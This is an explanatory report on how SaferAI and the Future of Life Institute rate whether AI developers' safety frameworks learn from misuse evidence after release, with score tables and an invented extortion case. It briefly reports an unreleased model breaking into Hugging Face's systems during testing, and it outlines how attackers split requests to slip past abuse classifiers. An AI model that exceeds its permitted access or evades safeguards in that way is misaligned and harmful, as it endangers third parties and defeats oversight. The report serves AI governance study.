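# How outside ratings judge whether AI developers' safety frameworks learn from evidence after release

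## What does it mean for a safety framework to learn from evidence after release?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, add that the document should justify why its practices keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, though laws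 in the EU and California now refer to these documents.

Most frameworks require the developer to have stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two such levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must already be in place during development. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

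OpenAI based that decision on tests before release. A framework learns from evidence after release when what people do with a released model changes how the developer assesses or limits the risk. This is narrower than revision. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates over time, but a developer doesn't need evidence from use to update a policy so that it is clearer, satisfies a new law or eases a burden.

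### Why tests before release are not enough

Before release, developers rely mainly on capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that test what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives several reasons why the results may not predict what happens after release. Testers may give the model less computing power per answer, fewer attempts and weaker tools than a future user could. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a score. Most evaluations test one model in isolation, whereas real tasks have vague goals and involve other people and systems. Few evaluations measure how much a model helps a human attacker, and realistic trials of this are slow and expensive.

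Even a perfect capability test would not fully measure risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

The risks a model poses may also change after it is tested. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of long inputs. A model that learned little dangerous biology in training may still become helpful if a user can supply the knowledge in the prompt, and a risk assessment based only on what the model learned in training then needs revision. Attackers can also build better tools around an unchanged model. Stelling and colleagues conclude that safeguards may need updating even when the model's own capabilities stay constant.

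Safety practices in older high-risk industries evolved as people learned from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on the same process, since some harms could be irreversible or global in scale. This is a serious objection to relying on evidence gathered after release, because correcting a risk assessment after a catastrophe is too late. Developers therefore need to learn mostly from smaller events, such as failed attempts, partly successful attacks, and safeguards that failed without causing great damage.

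### What counts as post-deployment evidence

Ziosi and colleagues sort the information that developers can gather after release into three categories. Integration and usage data show where a model is used, by sector, region and type of application. Application-level data show what users do with it, through activity logs, feedback channels and reports of flaws. Impact and incident data cover real-world harm and include public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which depends on voluntary reports.

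Only a fairly small part of this evidence is relevant to catastrophic misuse: cases of misuse, failures of safeguards, incidents, and changes in what attackers can do. Ziosi and colleagues describe how to link the different kinds of data and use them to review a risk analysis as an open problem that challenges established risk management. They classify developers' weak incentives for monitoring separately, as a shortcoming of implementation.

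Developers can also learn from incidents that happen before customers use a model, but these are not evidence after release. During testing in July 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards restructured its research systems to cut them off from the live internet and now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It is also hard to match a change to its cause. OpenAI maintained that its tighter measures were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

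### Four terms from risk management

Much of the vocabulary in the ratings comes from Campos and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, one of the raters. They adapt risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use event trees to trace an initial fault forward to its consequences, and fault trees to trace a failure back to its possible causes. Regulators in such industries also set a risk tolerance, a level of risk that nobody may exceed. In US aviation, the limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set itself a comparable limit as of early 2025.

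Four terms matter for what follows:

- A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a model's capability could lead to a particular harm. Example: a criminal group uses a language model to find a weakness in a company's software, breaks in and deploys malware, with an estimated probability for each step.
- A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal of how high a risk is. Example: the model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.
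- A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Example: a score of 60% on Cybench.
- A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works. Example: the number of interactions per month in which users get past the model's restrictions, a practice known as jailbreaking.

Campos and colleagues connect a threshold to a control in an example they call fictional. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must keep its security at level 3, on a scale of protection against model theft, to hold the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The risk model links the tolerance, the threshold and the required control, so fixing any two determines the third. If evidence from use shows that one step toward the harm is easier than the developer assumed, and the tolerance stays the same, the developer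 must either lower the threshold or improve the control.

Campos and colleagues want developers to keep measuring both kinds of indicator after release, to count real incidents with the help of usage logs, and to set thresholds on some of those counts in case the earlier risk modelling was too optimistic. They also want developers to watch signals outside the company, such as growing use of language models for cybercrime.

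### The loop in five steps

The path from a finding to a change, the feedback loop, has five steps:

1. Detect. Someone notices a misuse case, a safeguard failure or an incident.
2. Analyse. The developer works out what happened and what the model contributed.
3. Pass on. The analysis reaches whoever owns the risk assessment.
4. Change. The owner revises the risk model, a threshold, a safeguard or a deployment decision, or concludes for stated reasons that all of them can stay.
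5. Record and disclose. The developer writes down what changed and why, and publishes as much of it as is safe.

An invented case shows what each step involves. In its risk model for cyber extortion, a developer assumes that 200 small criminal groups a year will try to use its AI model to attack a company. It assumes that one in five would get into the company's network, one in twenty of those would reach critical systems, and half of those would extort money. This gives 200 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1 successful attack a year, within the developer's tolerance of two. The AI model scored 45% on the cyber tests, below the 60% threshold, and the developer released it with ordinary safeguards.

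Some months later a classifier, a smaller AI system that scans traffic for signs of abuse, flags an account. The group using the account has built a tool that splits an attack into harmless-looking requests and tries again whenever one fails. The developer might have seen nothing unusual if the group had spread its requests over many accounts or reached the model through another company's product.

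The enforcement team bans the account within the hour. Many cases could end there, with the risk model's estimate still at "one in twenty". In a slower analysis, the investigators reconstruct twelve break-ins and find that the group spread through the network in three of them, or one in four. They also have to ask whether the group would have succeeded without the model, and whether it was unusually skilled. Twelve break-ins by one group are limited evidence, and criminals who get caught may differ from those who do not.

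The analysis then has to reach the person responsible for the risk. Campos and colleagues recommend that each risk have an owner, a named person accountable for managing it, and that the company keep a register of each risk's current indicators, safeguards and remaining level. In the invented company, the investigators enforce the terms of use, while the risk owner works with the people who test new models. If the investigators brief the lawyers and publish a post about the criminals they stopped, but never write to the risk owner, the finding doesn't reach the framework, even though everyone has done their job. A finding can also fail to change a framework because the framework doesn't cover the risk. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle them partly by investigating misuse, including influence operations. A finding about such an operation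 may well lead to action, but the framework has no persuasion threshold for it to change.

Suppose the risk owner does receive the analysis and accepts the new figure. The estimate becomes 200 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5 attacks a year. Safeguards must now stop at least 60% of these attacks to bring the number back to two, whereas the old estimate required no extra protection. The developer can repeat its tests with a comparable tool to see whether the model then passes 60%, or it can lower the threshold. It can train the classifier to look at series of requests instead of single ones. It can also restrict the features the tool relied on to customers whose identity it has checked.

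A developer may be tempted to retrain the classifier and change nothing else. That stops the group's trick, but the next model goes through the same tests, without the tool, against the same threshold. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) takes this narrower approach. Anthropic intended to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, incident response, bug bounties, and adversarial testing, and to respond to new jailbreaks with rapid patching and retraining. The plan for these deployment safeguards uses evidence of misuse to improve the filter, but includes no process for using it to revise the threat model or the capability threshold. A quick process makes sense because jailbreaks need a fix within hours or days and few would justify a new risk assessment, but it falls short when a case does justify one and no one asks for it.

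The last step is to record why the framework changed. Without the case behind a new threshold, the next risk owner cannot tell when the reason for it has lapsed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the developer learned something or changed the threshold for convenience. Anthropic logs each revision of its policy in public, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists this revision among the policy changes since the previous report. Anthropic has committed to issue such reports every three to six months and to cover all its publicly deployed models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Outsiders can therefore see that the threshold changed, but the log entry includes no finding from use that prompted the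 change. OpenAI credited its 2025 update partly to "lessons from the field", which is too general to trace to any particular case.

### Promised, running, working

Ratings often blur three questions: does the framework promise a loop, does the loop run, and does it work?

Anyone can check the promise by reading the framework, but its strength depends on the wording. "We may update our assessment where appropriate" commits a developer to very little, while "We will review the risk model within 30 days of a confirmed misuse case" is a meaningful commitment because the developer could break it.

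A dated record of an actual case would show whether a developer runs the loop in practice. It would include the alert, the investigators' analysis, the entry in the risk register and the revised estimate. A developer may do less than its framework says, or more. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share them. They also acknowledge that a company may do more internally than it discloses, in which case their scores would underrate it.

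A developer can follow every step of a feedback loop and still find that it doesn't work. The invented developer might accept "one in four" from a group far more skilled than most, and then focus on the wrong step. To find out whether the loop works, it would have to compare its predictions with what happened, a practice that Ziosi and colleagues trace to an international standard on risk assessment techniques. That comparison can still mislead. If the developer detects fewer attacks the following year, its safeguards may have improved, or attackers may have learned to hide. Having its own testers stage a known number of attacks would help it tell which. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own method, a company can earn a good score for having capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model.

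Three outside groups supply most of the scores. SaferAI's assessment, by Stelling and colleagues, scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, some of which cover monitoring after release. It considers only the text of the frameworks, so it measures what developers promise. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, publishes the AI Safety Index, which also covers company practices beyond the frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues cite had 33 indicators in six domains. AI Lab Watch also scores companies on a broad range of safety practices, and its results can differ sharply from SaferAI's. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored them almost equally.

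## What did SaferAI find at each company?

Three of SaferAI's 65 criteria come close to the feedback loop, and together they decide about 3% of a company's overall score:

- Monitoring safeguards (criterion 3.2.2.1). Does the company commit to ongoing monitoring that would show when a safeguard no longer works well enough?
- Finding new risks (3.2.4.1). Does it have a structured process, once a model is in use, for finding new kinds of risk or new routes to harms it already tracks?
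- Feeding them back (3.2.4.2). If it finds such a risk, does it redo its risk modelling?

Stelling and colleagues give a framework 0% if it does not mention the practice, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% if it covers it partially, 50% if it covers it moderately but with important gaps, and 75% if it covers it in substantial detail. No company reached the two higher scores, 90% and 100%, on these three criteria. The twelve companies include the best-known developers, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Naver of South Korea, and two smaller developers, Cohere and Magic.

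| Company | Overall score | Monitoring safeguards | Finding new risks | Feeding them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 50% (results table: 75%) | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% (text: 75%) | 10% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 25% (text: 10%) | 0% |
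| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Stelling and colleagues report that nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less on feeding new risks back, and six of those nine score 0%. The median score is 5%, compared with 25% for monitoring safeguards. Companies promise little on either, but they promise more on monitoring safeguards than on reconsidering the risks those safeguards address.

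### Which figures the table uses

The paper's text and its tables differ in places. The overall scores above come from the headline table; the detailed results table puts five companies one point higher. The other three columns follow the detailed results table, except for Meta's score for finding new risks. That table lists 75%, but the text and the full entry on Meta both give 50%, with reasons, so 50% is the better figure.

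Two scores differ between the text and the results table, and neither difference has been resolved. For monitoring safeguards, Google DeepMind scores 75% in the text but 50% in the table. Monitoring safeguards counts for 40% of its group of criteria, and two others, on which Google DeepMind scores 10% and 0%, count for 30% each. The table's subtotal for the group is 23%, which fits a score of 50% (0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 23). A score of 75% would give 33%. For finding new risks, xAI scores 10% in the text but 25% in the table. The table's subtotal fits 25%, but according to the text, nine companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, which is correct only if xAI scored 10%. Neither difference affects the scores for feeding new risks back.

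### Why Meta leads on feeding new risks back

Meta ranks fourth overall and scores below the median on governance, but it scores well above every other company on feeding newly identified risks back into its framework. The framework starts from the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent and lists threat scenarios that could lead to them. Meta writes that it may need to add outcomes later, possibly in "entirely novel risk domains", or because of changes that "bring new kinds of threat actors into scope". It holds periodic workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and designs a test for each one they find.

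Stelling and colleagues give Meta 75% for describing how a new risk leads to a new assessment, but only 50% for how it finds new risks. Meta sets no dates for its workshops, leaves their format open and does not explain why they would turn up risks that nobody has thought of. Meta must also hold a further threat modelling exercise if a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end. Stelling and colleagues criticise this condition because a less capable model could already do harm. They call it the only trigger, which seems slightly too harsh, because Meta promises periodic exercises regardless.

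The condition matters for misuse. In the invented extortion case, criminals ran the attacks and used the model for part of the work. The nearest scenario in Meta's framework is the fully automated compromise of a company whose systems are up to date and protected by multi-factor authentication. Twelve partly assisted break-ins would probably not meet that condition, even if they revealed a lot about one step of the risk model. A later workshop might discuss them, but Meta does not commit to bringing misuse cases to it.

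Another passage in Meta's framework comes closer to the loop. Meta considers it necessary to "observe models in their deployed context" and uses what it observes to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. It adds: "We will update our Framework based on these observations." Stelling and colleagues count this under monitoring safeguards and give it 50%, because Meta doesn't explain how it monitors, how often, or how it judges adequacy. Still, the commitment is firm and covers ordinary evidence from use as well as new kinds of risk.

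Meta may have trouble collecting that evidence because it intends to keep releasing models openly, and a developer cannot see what people do with a model they run on their own computers. Meta lists better monitoring of open models after release as a topic for further work. Its framework also gives little detail on who would handle a finding, scoring 10% each for naming risk owners and for incident procedures.

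### Why the two highest-ranked companies score low

Anthropic comes first overall but gets 0% for finding new risks after release and 10% for incorporating them into its framework. Stelling and colleagues write that it has no process for identifying novel risks. Its rank comes largely from its scores for governance (49%) and risk treatment as a whole (41%). Under the rating's weights, matching Meta on both new-risk criteria would raise Anthropic's overall score by only 0.7 points.

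Anthropic does better on monitoring safeguards. For models under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections for more dangerous capabilities, it had to state in advance what evidence would show that these protections were keeping risk within the range it had accepted, and to set out how it would check them "on a reasonable cadence". Naming the evidence in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But this review checks performance against a range Anthropic has already accepted, and doesn't require anyone to ask whether the threat model behind that range is still right.

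Anthropic also gets 100% for how often it evaluates its models. It is the only company to set both a time interval and an increase in computing power that trigger new tests. METR lists commitments on timing among the elements that frameworks share, and gives evaluation after deployment as one example. But retesting a released model is different from learning from its use. A retest can show that newer tools have made the model more capable, but it reflects real attackers' methods only if the testers know about them.

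The scores suggest that companies treat how often they evaluate models and how they handle new risks as separate matters. Naver gets 90% for evaluation frequency, with tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Magic gets 50%, but each gets 0% on both new-risk criteria. Meta scores highest on incorporating new risks but gets 0% for frequency.

OpenAI's scores on the three criteria resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI once promised more. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new ones as they emerged. It later dropped the workstream, and Stelling and colleagues write that keeping it would have raised OpenAI's score on identifying risks. OpenAI now scores 0% for identifying unknown risks before release and 10% for finding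 them afterwards.

### Parts of a loop that do not connect

Several companies with low scores have parts of a loop in their frameworks. Microsoft gets 10% on all three criteria, yet it offers channels through which employees, customers and outsiders can report serious incidents. Every six months it holds "an explicit discussion" of how the framework may need to improve, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any changes. It also says it will frequently revisit its list of tracked capabilities.

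Stelling and colleagues give Microsoft only 10% because it does not tie its monitoring to whether safeguards work, and does not explain how the six-monthly discussion would cover risks found after release. A meeting every six months is a more definite promise than Meta's "periodic" workshops, and Microsoft names the person who reviews the outcome, so one could argue that the score is too low. But in the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, Microsoft never commits to putting incident reports on the meeting's agenda, so it could follow the framework and hold every discussion on time without considering a single report.

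Cohere gets 50% for finding new risks, level with Meta, and 0% for feeding them back into its framework. The framework excludes risks from AI systems that act or replicate on their own because Cohere considers research on them still immature. Stelling and colleagues object that Cohere does not indicate what would change that decision. If Cohere found such a risk in one of its deployed models, its framework would give no guidance on whether to start tracking it. The 50% score is also hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion section, where Stelling and colleagues state that only Meta commits to scanning for new risks after release.

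To identify risks, xAI observes how people use its deployed models, but it apparently looks only for the kinds of risk it already covers. It therefore loses points on a criterion about novel risks. This restriction matters less for misuse, since many misuse cases will involve familiar dangers such as cyberattacks. The more serious gap is that SaferAI gives xAI 0% for feeding findings back into its risk models. xAI publishes one of the most detailed risk models of any company, with five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, and evidence from use could correct individual steps.

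Amazon and G42 commit to sharing findings with others. Amazon plans to exchange "threat patterns and indicators" with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It gets 75% for sharing information but 0% for feeding new risks into its own risk modelling. G42 promises to share threat intelligence with industry partners and gets 90% for sharing, but only 25% on each of the three criteria in the table. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so there is reason for some caution about G42's third place overall.

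The frameworks seldom commit a company to revising its account of how harm could happen, whether a finding comes from use or from red-teaming. In red-teaming, companies ask experts to attack a model before release and look for flaws. Stelling and colleagues checked whether red-teaming findings lead to new risk modelling. Eleven companies, including Meta, score 0% on this measure, and NVIDIA scores 10%.

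Frameworks are also weak at tracking changes in what attackers can do. SaferAI separately rates whether companies monitor risk outside their own models. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, because it considers "model independent information" when it assesses risk. Meta gets 25% for recognising that the cost of misuse may fall over time. Nine of the companies score 10% or less.

### What Google DeepMind removed

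Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework showed the clearest loss of detail on evidence from use when version 3.0 replaced version 2.0 in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and lowered the company's score for monitoring safeguards because of two changes.

The first concerns what the company looks at. Version 2.0 listed four inputs to monitoring after release:

- "misuse or misuse attempt incidents";
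- results from continued testing of models with their safeguards in place;
- statistics on the company's own intelligence, monitoring and escalation processes;
- updated threat modelling.

Version 3.0 has only the general term "post-market monitoring".

The second change concerns what Google DeepMind does with the result. The company explains why it considers a model safe in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Under version 2.0, red-teaming and revisions to the threat models "will" lead to an updated safety case. Under version 3.0, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

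If Google DeepMind had found the extortion group from the invented case under version 2.0 of its framework, the group's break-ins would have been a named input to monitoring. If the investigators' figure of one in four had then led the company to revise its threat model, it would have had to revise the safety case too. Under version 3.0, the same people could do the same work, but they could also close the case after banning the account, and outsiders could not point to anything in the framework that they had violated.

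Google DeepMind also made it harder to see who would decide. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, but version 3.0 replaces them with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders no longer know which body should receive a finding.

The company may have shortened the text because a general term can cover kinds of evidence that a list would miss, and its internal process may not have changed. Stelling and colleagues allow for that, but object that the company made the changes without clearly justifying them. If the company wanted more flexibility, it could have kept the list and described it as incomplete.

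Google DeepMind still compares well with the other companies after the revision. In the paper's text, Stelling and colleagues call its sentence on post-market monitoring the most explicit in any framework, although elsewhere they list the same sentence as a weakening. In their company summary, they also still praise Google DeepMind for three councils that version 3.0 no longer names. Parts of the assessment may therefore reflect the older version. That may not explain the two different scores for monitoring safeguards, however, because the text supports the higher score with a quotation from version 3.0.

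xAI also weakened its commitments during the assessment, though SaferAI counted the effect under other criteria. In February 2025 it committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August it wrote that it "may notify" them.

### Do the scores still describe the current frameworks?

The scores are for older versions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and finished before version 3 came out in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. The estimates below use SaferAI's criteria to gauge some effects of the known changes, but they are an independent reading, not SaferAI's scores.

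Anthropic's most relevant addition is the fixed schedule of risk reports. Version 2.2 required only a "reasonable" interval between reviews, so the schedule would probably raise Anthropic's score on monitoring safeguards, provided the reports cover how the safeguards performed in use. It would help less with the score on feeding new risks back, because that criterion requires a newly found risk to trigger new risk modelling, and a company can describe a risk in a scheduled report without revising its risk model. Anthropic's threshold revision of May 2026 comes closer to meeting that criterion, but it wasn't based on any published finding from use.

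Version 3 also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues consider this revision better explained than most, because Anthropic published its reasoning at length. The revision still removes a promised response to evidence, because under the old text, evidence that safeguards were inadequate could have committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for its policy on putting development on hold, and version 3 would probably score lower.

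OpenAI's scores may also soon be out of date. OpenAI could use the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, reported by The Free Press Journal, to restore the workstream for new categories of risk and to state what kind of misuse would lead it to review a threshold.

The Future of Life Institute finds that the updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Without numbers, it is harder to show from misuse cases that a company set a threshold too high, which would weaken a feedback loop. Unclear decision authority would also weaken it, because investigators may not know whom to tell.

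Readers of any later version of Google DeepMind's framework should check whether it again names misuse incidents among its inputs and whether "may" has changed back to "will". For Meta, they should check whether a misuse case that falls short of a complete threat scenario now leads to a new threat modelling exercise.

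## How does the FLI AI Safety Index treat evidence from deployed models?

The AI Safety Index covers what developers do as well as what they promise, so it could give credit for a feedback loop that no framework mentions. But none of its 37 indicators is about such a loop. Parts of the loop fall under several indicators in different domains, and reviewers grade only whole domains, so a grade doesn't show whether evidence of misuse changed anything at a company. The grading sheets are more informative because they contain the evidence the reviewers used.

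The latest edition that the Future of Life Institute lists is Summer 2026, published in July. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Mistral and the three Chinese companies have published no safety framework, so the evidence below mainly concerns the other five.

### From evidence to grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gather the evidence, and an outside panel grades it. For this edition, they collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources such as technical reports on models, research papers, company policies and news reports. FLI also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. xAI did not answer it, for the first time since the first edition. Cumming (2025) reported for FLI in *AI Company Safety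 Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies also took part in the previous survey.

Sixteen of the survey questions are about whistleblowing, six about external testing before release, and three about models used inside the company. Nine more cover safety practices, frameworks and teams together, which leaves few questions to cover how a company acts on what it learns from customers' use.

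The seven reviewers come from universities and non-profit organisations. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Reviewers grade the domains that match their expertise, giving each company a letter from A+ to F in each domain. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. FLI averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential.

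The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. This seriously limits its ability to judge whether companies use evidence gathered after release to update their safety frameworks, because investigators brief risk owners entirely inside the company. The index's cut-off date also excludes the July breach of Hugging Face and everything OpenAI changed afterwards.

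### Where the parts of the loop fall

| Indicator | Domain | What reviewers assess | Nearest step in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Treatment | Safety Frameworks | Safeguards, and whether the company monitors risks and safeguards from training through deployment | Detect |
| Risk Governance | Safety Frameworks | Who owns and oversees risks, and what the company discloses, including incidents | Pass on; record and disclose |
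| Major Safety Incidents & Response | Current Harms | Publicly reported incidents, and how the company responded to each | Change |
| Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | Information Sharing | Commitments and track record on reporting incidents to governments and peers | Record and disclose |
| Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | Existential Safety | Controls that detect and prevent models acting against their developer's intentions during internal use | Detect, but only inside the company |
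| Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities | Risk Assessment | Rewards for outsiders who find and disclose safety flaws | Detect |

The biggest gap is in the fourth step, because no indicator covers whether a finding led a company to revise a risk model or a capability threshold. Another Safety Frameworks indicator, Risk Analysis & Evaluation, covers whether a company has set measurable thresholds and tied them to safeguards, but not whether it has ever changed those thresholds. A company could collect evidence for years that a threshold was too high and never lower it, and reviewers would have no indicator designed to catch this.

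FLI's grading sheets list legal and voluntary rules next to the companies' practices. One of these rules is a measure in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies set their risk thresholds using several kinds of evidence, including monitoring after release. This comes close to requiring companies to update their frameworks using evidence from deployed models. However, FLI gave reviewers these rules as context, not as a marking scheme. The company entries beside this measure cover how each company defines severe harm and what levels of risk it distinguishes, but not whether evidence from use informed those definitions.

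The same sheet summarises a voluntary Chinese standard for assessing how well an organisation monitors AI risks. Its criteria include how often the organisation monitors, what tools it uses and how quickly it responds to new problems. FLI could have sorted its evidence on the five companies by these criteria, which would have made their monitoring much easier to compare.

### What reviewers saw about monitoring after release

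One row of the sheet, under Risk Treatment, compares how companies monitor risks against thresholds they set in advance. In that row, only Google DeepMind's entry includes a way for an incident to lead to a revised risk assessment.

The entry describes version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, monitoring after release now includes detecting and reporting incidents in the framework's risk areas, and Google DeepMind uses the results to improve its tools, training, policies and responses. This restores some of the detail that version 3.0 lost, although FLI's summary doesn't mention misuse attempts by name. The company still says only that it "may" update its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards.

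Google DeepMind reassesses a model when a later version is meaningfully more capable, and it reviews its whole safety framework at least once a year. A misuse case does not by itself trigger a reassessment or a review, though the company may review the framework sooner if it begins to doubt the framework's adequacy.

Anthropic's entry in the monitoring row covers capability thresholds, the risk that remains after safeguards, and how Anthropic compares itself with competitors, but not evidence from use. That evidence is in other rows and comes from a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, last updated in March 2026. It covers large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on more extreme catastrophes.

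Under the second framework, Anthropic identifies risks partly through "insights from monitoring deployed models" and investigations of serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute also lists post-release threat intelligence as one way Anthropic judges whether it needs more safeguards. This text would probably score higher than the 0% SaferAI gave for finding new risks after release, because it at least includes evidence from use as a source. But the sheet includes no deadline for acting on such evidence and no requirement to revise the risk model in response.

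For the extortion group in the invented case, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework would matter more than its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The framework has two, one for meaningful assistance to attackers and one for fully autonomous operations. It also defines the remaining risk partly by the probability of harm, so the investigators' figure of one in four is directly relevant.

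The sheet describes version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 29 April 2026. A reviewer who relied on the sheet would have missed Anthropic's May threshold revision, even though it fell within FLI's evidence period.

OpenAI's entry on monitoring covers only the period before release. OpenAI runs automated tests, follows up with more intensive ones where needed, and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well it works, and the remaining risk. A misuse finding would fit in the next model's Safeguards Report, but the sheet includes no requirement to include it.

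Elsewhere in the Index, FLI praises OpenAI for regularly reporting on how it disrupts malicious use of its systems. Reviewers therefore had evidence that OpenAI detects and discloses misuse, but the monitoring row did not show them how those cases affect OpenAI's risk assessments. The row may also understate what OpenAI promises, since SaferAI gave the company 50% for monitoring its safeguards.

Meta's entry is also thin. Meta "may" re-evaluate its safeguards periodically as risks and industry practices change, and it calls for research on better ways to monitor models after release. The entry omits Meta's firmer commitment, which SaferAI had quoted, to update its framework based on what it observes in deployment.

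However, the Future of Life Institute describes a lower threshold for threat modelling than the one SaferAI criticised. Meta conducts an exercise if a model is likely to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, so the model no longer has to carry out the whole scenario. Twelve partly assisted break-ins could be relevant, provided they pointed towards one of the catastrophic outcomes on Meta's list. The condition still depends on what Meta concludes about its model, and the sheet includes no commitment to revisit that conclusion after a misuse case.

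xAI tracks its models' safety through public benchmarks and watches how people use Grok on the social network X. It also checks whether its benchmarks are adequate, partly by comparing them with other benchmarks. A comparison with real misuse would be a better check, because two benchmarks can share the same blind spot.

### Who would receive a finding

The sheet's rows on governance show where a finding could go:

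- At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, proposes policy changes and receives reports of non-compliance.
- At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews threat models and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision.
- At Meta, a Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for risk assessment, safeguards and updates to the framework, under the Chief AI Officer.
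- At Google DeepMind, the framework still refers to an "appropriate governance function" and identifies no decision-making body.
- At xAI, individual risks have owners, but the framework provides for no body to advise or oversee them.

Meta has improved at naming risk owners since SaferAI gave it only 10% on that measure. Google DeepMind has the clearest written process for revising a safety case after an incident, but outsiders still don't know who makes the final decision.

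An audit could show whether findings reach these people. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the review will cover compliance with procedures, not substantive outcomes. A reviewer could therefore check that Anthropic issued its risk reports on time, but would not have to judge whether the reports drew the right conclusions from misuse. OpenAI's framework provides for independent audits of security controls. FLI found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

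### Incidents and internal monitoring

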